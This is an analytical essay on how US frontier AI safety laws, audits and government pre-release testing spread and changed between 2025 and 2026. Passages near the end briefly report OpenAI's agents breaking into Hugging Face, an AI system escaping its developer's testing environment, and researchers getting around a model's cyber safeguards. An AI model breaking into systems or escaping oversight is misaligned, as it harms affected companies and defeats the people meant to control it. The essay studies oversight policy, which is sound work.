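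It did not get past the governor. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it later, as Kathy Hochul did on 19 December 2025. "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," she wrote in a memo quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She and the legislative leaders used SB 53 as the framework for the deal, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

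The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the first version and replaces it with a lightly edited version of SB 53's text. The definition of catastrophic risk even keeps California's term "theft by false pretense", although New York's penal law generally calls that crime larceny.

New York kept some provisions of its own. A developer must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It must also describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office within the state's financial regulator administers the act, and the large developers fund the office. But New York dropped the deployment ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

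New York's legislature was willing to pass text copied from the vetoed SB 1047, but Governor Hochul insisted on text from SB 53, which California's governor had already signed. This suggests that enactment gave SB 53's wording an authority that SB 1047's never had. However, this is only one case, and Hochul may simply have wanted a weaker law, or the same rules for companies in both states.

| Text | Name of the document | Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Maximum fine | Duty begins |
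|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety and security protocol | Yes | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | Never |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Safety and security protocol | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced |
| SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | No | $1 million | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Frontier AI framework | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
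| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI framework | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER bill | Frontier AI framework | No | $1 million per violation per day | A year after enactment |

### Illinois and Utah

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Daily Herald reported him as saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The three states now share "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois added a requirement for an annual independent audit.

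Illinois seems to have drawn on both of its predecessors. Its fines and 72-hour deadline match New York's. SB 1047 also had a 72-hour deadline, so New York may have taken the number from the vetoed bill and Illinois from New York, while California abandoned it. But a drafter could also have taken it from the EU's privacy law, which sets the same deadline for reporting data breaches, so the match is only weak evidence of borrowing.

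A related Illinois bill, *SB3312*, gives a clearer sign of copying from California. It has the same title as SB 315 and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute. Wiener had proposed one called CalCompute in SB 1047 and again in SB 53. There is no obvious reason to put a public computing cluster in a safety law, so the Illinois drafter probably had the California text at hand.

Legislators have also begun to apply the duty to other subjects. Another Illinois bill, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require developers and large chatbot providers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a plan for public safety and child protection, using the same verbs in the same order as SB 53.

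In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced a bill, opposed by the White House, to make large developers publish safety plans. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. The bill shows that the idea has supporters outside Democratic states, though his plan to reintroduce it doesn't yet show that the idea has lasted in Utah.

### Proving descent by wording

The FRONTIER bill, which Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, is a good text on which to try the tests for descent. Its two basic definitions can be set beside those in SB 53:

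| Part of the definition | SB 53 | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model: data | "Trained on a broad data set" | "Trained on a broad data set" |
| Foundation model: purpose | "Designed for generality of output" | "Designed for generality of output" |
| Foundation model: uses | "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Foundation model: extra condition | None | "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" |
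| Frontier model: measure | "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations | "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations |
| Frontier model: later training | "or other material modifications" | "or other substantial modification" |

The word "distinctive" is stronger evidence that the definition was borrowed than the shared ideas are. Almost anyone defining a foundation model would mention broad data and many uses, but a drafter starting from scratch would more naturally have written "different" or "distinct" tasks.

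In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a definition of "foundation model" for the AI Act that also combined "generality of output" with "distinctive tasks". Negotiators later dropped it, and the final Act instead defines "general-purpose AI model", with "distinct tasks". A definition that the EU discarded has therefore ended up in American law. Obernolte's drafters could in principle have taken the phrase from the Parliament's text. But the Parliament wrote "broad data at scale", whereas both American texts have "broad data set", so the copying almost certainly took place within the United States.

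A federal bill needs the extra condition because Congress regulates companies mostly through its power over interstate commerce. The FRONTIER bill's drafters also needed another term for changes to a model, because the bill already uses "material modification" for changes to a framework.

The frameworks section of Obernolte's draft also seems to contain a copying slip, a phrase left over from SB 53's longer list of topics. SB 53 lists "Applying mitigations" as a separate topic, and later topics refer back to those mitigations. Obernolte's draft omits that topic but still has developers review "such mitigation" before deployment. Apart from a passing mention of methods for risk mitigation, the phrase has nothing to refer to.

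The wording can't show which state's law the drafters worked from, because New York's amended act contains the same definitions as California's SB 53. Either way, the definitions trace back to the California law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as closely related statutes, but it does so to explain which state laws the bill would displace.

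The framework duty is close to California's but adds minimum requirements for frameworks, which the new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set and could later tighten. The obvious weakness of SB 53 is that a developer can comply by publishing a vague framework and following it. Minimum requirements would prevent that.

### The European code of practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, while Wiener was still rewriting SB 53. Independent experts had drafted the Code in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act.

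The Code's chapter on safety and security is for developers of models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A signatory writes a "Safety and Security Framework", defines tiers of risk, tests its models against them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Signatories commit not to go ahead until they have reduced any unacceptable risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

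The EU's frameworks are similar in content to the American ones but worded differently. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers in California must post their frameworks online, whereas developers in the EU mainly submit theirs to the regulator.

The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. After two months, it is too early to tell whether the Commission will use these powers against a developer with a weak framework.

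### Did the statutes copy each other or the companies?

The American laws most likely drew on both the companies' policies and other American bills. If each legislature had worked from the policies independently, the laws would cover similar topics in different words, which is roughly how the EU's Code compares with SB 53. Instead, the American texts share whole sentences, and the phrase "theft by false pretense" did not come from any company policy.

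The topics, however, were already in the companies' policies by 2023 or 2024: capability thresholds, safeguards tied to them, security for model weights and a review before deployment. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, with a finding that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" such frameworks as "an industry best practice". New York copied that finding too.

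So the framework did not come from policy work alone. Company staff wrote the first versions, which rely on tests that came out of technical research on dangerous capabilities. Legislators and advocates added the legal definitions, the penalties and the duty to report incidents to a government.

### Whether the law added anything

One objection is that this idea survived because it required developers to change so little. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do, and that Anthropic said as much when it endorsed the law. Governors removed the parts of SB 1047 that would have made developers act differently, especially the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. On this account, clauses last partly because nobody powerful objects to them.

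Defenders of the laws can reply that a legal duty does more than a voluntary promise. A developer now faces a fine if it ignores its own framework or makes a misleading statement about following it. Large developers that had published little or nothing have to catch up. And a company can't quietly delete its framework when a competitor gets ahead.

Anthropic tested that last point within two months of SB 53 taking effect. On 24 February 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version without the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

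SB 53 did not prevent this. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the pledge to pause was probably never legally binding. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law makes it hard for a developer to have no framework or to depart from the one it has, but does very little to stop the developer from weakening it.

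Under SB 1047, Anthropic could have rewritten its policy just as freely, but releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would still have been illegal. The EU's Code comes closer to that prohibition. Anthropic remains a signatory, so on paper it is still committed in Europe not to go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, regardless of its own current policy on pausing.

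## Independent audits: a clause dropped and restored

A large developer in California must follow its published safety framework, but no outsider routinely checks whether it does. SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit. Legislators put the same requirement into early versions of New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, then removed it from both. Illinois enacted the requirement in July 2026.

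### Removed in Albany and Sacramento

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026 to check their compliance with the bill's safety requirements. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits. Newsom did not object to either provision in his veto message.

The RAISE Act also originally required annual audits, but accounts of when it lost them conflict. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, written in June 2025 while the bill awaited Governor Hochul's decision, notes that the audit requirement was already gone, so legislators dropped it before the vote. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed the requirement and that it disappeared later, after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. But Hochul's deal of December 2025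 can't have removed it, because the bill she received no longer included it.

Newsom's working group recommended third-party assessments in its final report, published the week of MultiState's article. In July, Wiener added annual audits to SB 53, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the amendment as a way to carry out the group's advice. He removed the audits on 5 September, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted.

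It is unclear who asked for the September change. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the late amendments came out of talks between the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had worked on individual edits. Three days after the amendment, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). The timing suggests a link between the change and Anthropic's support, but the same amendment cut the fines, and Anthropic had spoken in favour of third-party testing since 2024.

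Both laws keep a remnant of the clause. They require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a developer can presumably comply by reporting that it hardly uses them.

California bills on companion chatbots (SB 243) and AI in health care (SB 503) also lost their audit clauses. As of July 2026, the state had never enacted an audit requirement for AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

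### What an Illinois audit checks

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in late May 2026. The vote was 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks. That section's requirements include publishing a framework, following it, reporting on new models and making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given the authority to enforce the rules.

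Illinois doesn't license auditors, so the developer picks its own. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result.

The auditor may see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must explain any material deviation from the rules, describe the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the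 report, the developer may still redact it, so the state might need some other legal power to read the full version. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that a developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time.

Suppose a developer says in its framework that it will test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons and hold back any that scores above 70. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test, that the latest model scored 64, and that the people who approved its release saw the score. The audit doesn't cover whether the test is any good or whether 70 is a sensible limit.

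The Illinois clause almost certainly derives from SB 1047. Both texts require the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" and the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The Illinois drafters could have taken the wording from SB 1047 itself or from one of the later bills that copied it.

One state's audit requirement may be enough to affect the whole industry. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to become a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models everywhere. Illinois also prevents developers from using weaker federal rules to avoid the audit. All three states let developers comply through equivalent federal rules, but Morrison Foerster points out that only Illinois requires those rules to include independent audits.

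### Licensed private verifiers

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield separately proposed a second design, "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and companies would have to hire one. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition among these regulators would produce better methods than an agency could develop alone. The government would have to withdraw licences from regulators that attracted customers by being lenient.

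Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored a version of this idea in California as SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if one of the private bodies had certified their model. By January 2026, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards, and it called the private bodies "independent verification organizations" (IVOs).

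Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the same term, "independent verification organization," in a discussion draft of a federal bill in June 2026. The term is unusual enough that the two sets of drafters are unlikely to have invented it separately.

### The two layers of the FRONTIER bill

In the June draft, an IVO would both check whether a large developer was complying with the rules and judge whether its safety measures were adequate. Obernolte and Trahan split these jobs in the FRONTIER bill, which they introduced on 23 July.

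The first layer is a yearly compliance audit for large frontier developers, and its wording is very close to Illinois's. Both texts call for an auditor that has hired people with "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models", and both list the contents of the report in the same order. The June draft had given this work to IVOs, so the federal drafters probably borrowed the Illinois clause in the weeks after it. They narrowed the clause so that the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework, but widened the auditor's access to include staff and computer systems.

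The second layer applies to very large developers, which must also hire an IVO licensed by the new Under Secretary of Commerce. In the example above, the IVO would have to ask whether 70 was a sensible limit. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the process would go like this:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
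2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about them.
3. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer forwards the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

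The bill's test of adequacy is loose. A developer passes if its model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple expected-value reading the developer would pass if the expected benefits were $11 billion. Regulators of aircraft or nuclear plants generally limit the risk itself, however useful the product.

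The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict. But the bill also shields them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

### What California signed in September 2026

Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. By then SB 813 had shrunk a good deal. As of 1 July it still had a commission that would write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither. (GovBuddy's own summary still describes the commission.)

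The law still provides a procedure for recognising IVOs. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm, the court may treat a completed audit as relevant but not conclusive. Little else remains of the original legal defence.

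AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 2029. From then on, only those who register may sell or carry out audits of AI compliance with state law, although licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the company for a year afterwards. Members of the public can report misconduct. In August 2025, a Senate committee held AB 1405 back, and the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put its cost at $5 million to $10 million a year.

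California therefore has rules for AI auditors but still doesn't make frontier developers hire one.

| Text | What the outsider checks | Who may do it | Must developers hire one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the framework section | Any competent party without a financial interest | Yes, if large, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER bill, first layer | Compliance with the developer's framework | Any competent party without a financial interest | Yes, if large |
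| FRONTIER bill, second layer | Whether risk is acceptably low | An IVO with a federal licence | Yes, if very large |
| California SB 813 | The risks of a model or system | An IVO designated by the state | No |
| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors, from 2029 | No |

Outside auditors also appear in a White House accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It is weak evidence that the audit clause persisted, because it matches the clause only in function and company boards have hired outside auditors for over a century.

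### What brought the clause back

The incidents of summer 2026 came too late to explain the Illinois law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July, days after Pritzker had signed. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft also predated the break-in. When they introduced the FRONTIER bill, a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The incident gave the sponsors a new argument for provisions they had mostly drafted already.

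The alarm may have contributed to the signatures in September, but California's legislature still removed the commission and the standards from SB 813 between 1 July and 30 August, while the incidents were in the news.

The shared wording shows that having a draft ready helped. But a ready draft can't be the whole explanation, because California legislators had much the same one in September 2025 and deleted it.

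The largest developers' positions changed between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI had complained about SB 53, but both it and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill. Anthropic had written in 2024 that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but doubted that anyone yet knew what the standards should be. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and auditing, with powers to block a release. The essay is a sign of the shift, but it came after the Illinois vote and so can't have caused the result.

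Industry support probably best explains why the clause passed in Illinois, but some of that support came in exchange for changes. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill.

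### Audits without standards

These trade groups argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others had made the same complaint about AB 1405, calling the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". Financial auditors, by contrast, work from detailed accounting rules and can lose their licences.

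The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditing expertise. It also points out that an Illinois audit compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, so it doesn't require agreement about what counts as safe. The law firm Cooley notes that the EU's Digital Services Act, a precedent outside AI, already requires independent audits of very large online platforms.

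The reply works only if frameworks are specific. NYU Stern gives the example of a company writing that it "may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find it had broken. The audit may even encourage such vagueness, because a developer that makes precise promises risks a published finding that it broke them. The FRONTIER bill would counter this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and having the IVO judge whether they are adequate, but Illinois has neither measure.

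Paying for audits is another difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR could hardly have done the work without OpenAI's help, and nothing suggests that the company influenced the findings. But an auditor that needs a developer's goodwill to get access has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer, but neither Illinois nor California has adopted the proposal.

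California's registry isn't due until a year after the first Illinois audits begin. Unless Illinois issues the guidance NYU Stern suggests, the first auditors will largely decide for themselves what an adequate audit involves, and developers will be able to hire the ones whose standards they prefer.

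## Government testing of models before release

The auditors that Illinois requires will check what a developer's staff did, but they won't test its models. A small office in the US Commerce Department has tested models since 2024, under both Biden and Trump. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but he later adopted a version of its idea about testing. In June 2026 he signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models early.

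### Reports and access under Biden

Biden's reporting duty required developers of models above the compute threshold to report the results of their own red-team tests. It didn't give the government access to the models, so officials would have read a company's account of its model without being able to check it.

The government got access to models through a separate arrangement. In 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results.

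The reporting duty covered every developer above the threshold, but they largely chose the tests themselves. The agreements let government staff choose their own tests and use classified knowledge of weapons, but only two companies had signed.

### What carried on after January 2025

The reporting duty ended with the order, but the agreements continued because neither they nor the institute depended on the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI still tested models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, it was to lead the government's national-security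 assessments of AI.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the Action Plan. Tom's Hardware wrote that every major US frontier lab now took part, although Meta was not among the five companies.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI can examine a model before release and test it again afterwards, in classified facilities if necessary. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, because testers need to know what an attacker could get out of the model if its safeguards failed. When a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn only that its safeguards worked that time. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

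Experts from other agencies join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024, two months before Trump revoked Biden's order.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. That is a fair description of the White House, but CAISI had only signed up more companies for work it was already doing. The testing procedure persisted because the office that ran it survived, so nobody had to revive it from an old draft. The compute threshold, by contrast, persisted by moving from one bill, SB 1047, to another, SB 53.

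### Mythos and the abandoned draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find very complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this greatly reduces the time hackers need to launch an attack. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of vulnerabilities.

CAISI was in a poor position to lead the response. That month the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up Anthropic equity to take the post. White House officials were reportedly worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over refusing to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. Chris Fall replaced Burns.

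Other officials took over. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, held two meetings with companies and trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use.

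By late May the White House had an executive order ready. Lennett reported that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing before abruptly postponing it.

Trump signed an order nearly identical to the May draft on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the draft, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. It also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

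### What the June order provides

The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main jobs to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. The three had 60 days to set up the following process:

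1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
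4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Press accounts are often imprecise about the third step. For example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking companies to share models before releasing them to the public. That is true, but the 30 days end at an event that comes before public release.

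Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order's 30-day limit, the government could have the model from 30 January, about three months before the public. If the public release were instead planned for 2 March, the government could have the model only 31 days before the public. The order sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and public release. It also sets no minimum length for the government's access, so a developer could offer two days and still meet the order's terms.

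The last part of the section bars reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that this concedes little, because the order cites no statute that allows compulsory licensing and courts would have blocked Trump from imposing it without one. Biden could make reporting compulsory because he relied on the Defense Production Act.

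| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Institute and CAISI agreements (from 2024) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology | A company signs an agreement | Score on a classified cyber benchmark |
| Duty or option | Duty to report the company's own test results | Option to let the government test | Option to give the government access |
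| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence over events, self-replication | Mainly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Responsible body | Commerce Department | AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
| Publicity | Threshold public, company reports confidential | Some results public until June 2026 | Benchmark classified, framework unpublished |

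The second order kept the first order's aim of letting the government learn about a model's dangerous abilities before the public can use it, but not the wording or the number. It also covers fewer dangers. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was not unusually good at hacking would fall outside the 2026 order. So would one that was unusually good at evading human control, a danger that Biden's order named in its definition of dual-use models. The later order does go further in one way, because the government can get the model itself.

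The 2026 trigger is better than the compute threshold, at least for cyber risk, because it depends on what a model can do. It can therefore cover capable models trained with too little compute to reach the threshold. But a developer can't tell on its own whether the trigger applies and has to ask the NSA.

### Two releases the government held up

The government went well beyond the voluntary process. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees,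 reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things and that defenders routinely did them. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after promising to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

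On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. The GPT-5.6 case supports that conclusion better than the Fable 5 case does. Commerce acted against Fable 5 after its release, using separate export powers that the June order neither created nor limited. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor.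 Still, two cases in one month don't establish how the government will treat the next model, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate.

If the critics are right, Trump now exercises more power over frontier developers than Biden's 2023 order claimed. The Center for American Progress notes that the order contained only two main kinds of regulation for AI and cloud companies, both small by comparison. Neither let the government hold back a model, so the power to do that can hardly count as a survival of the 2023 idea.

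It could also damage the older testing programme. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to restrictions. Anthropic had a testing agreement with the same department that shut off its models. Amazon's researchers raised the alarm, so Anthropic wasn't punished for what it had shown CAISI. But that may not much reassure a company deciding how much to show the government next time.

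### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline was 1 August. Two days later an official said the framework was complete, but the White House wouldn't say what was in it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August White House staff reviewed it with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. According to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration would show the framework only to participants.

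A coalition of groups from left and right asked for the White House's framework for testing AI models to be published. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It remained secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

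There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Published test questions could leak into training data, and a detailed list of cyber capabilities might help attackers. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing trusted partners or what happens when a developer disagrees with the NSA.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This would allow an independent check without making the benchmark public.

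Secrecy also limits how long the framework's ideas can outlast it. State senators could copy Biden's threshold because the Federal Register had printed it. If a later president revokes Executive Order 14409, outsiders will have only three printed pages, which omit the threshold and the details of how access works. Officials with the right clearance could still reuse the unpublished parts, but a legislator in Sacramento or Albany, or an advocacy group looking for a model bill, could not.

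### CAISI pushed aside

In the week after Trump signed the order, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, also reports that the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. A national-security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention CAISI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

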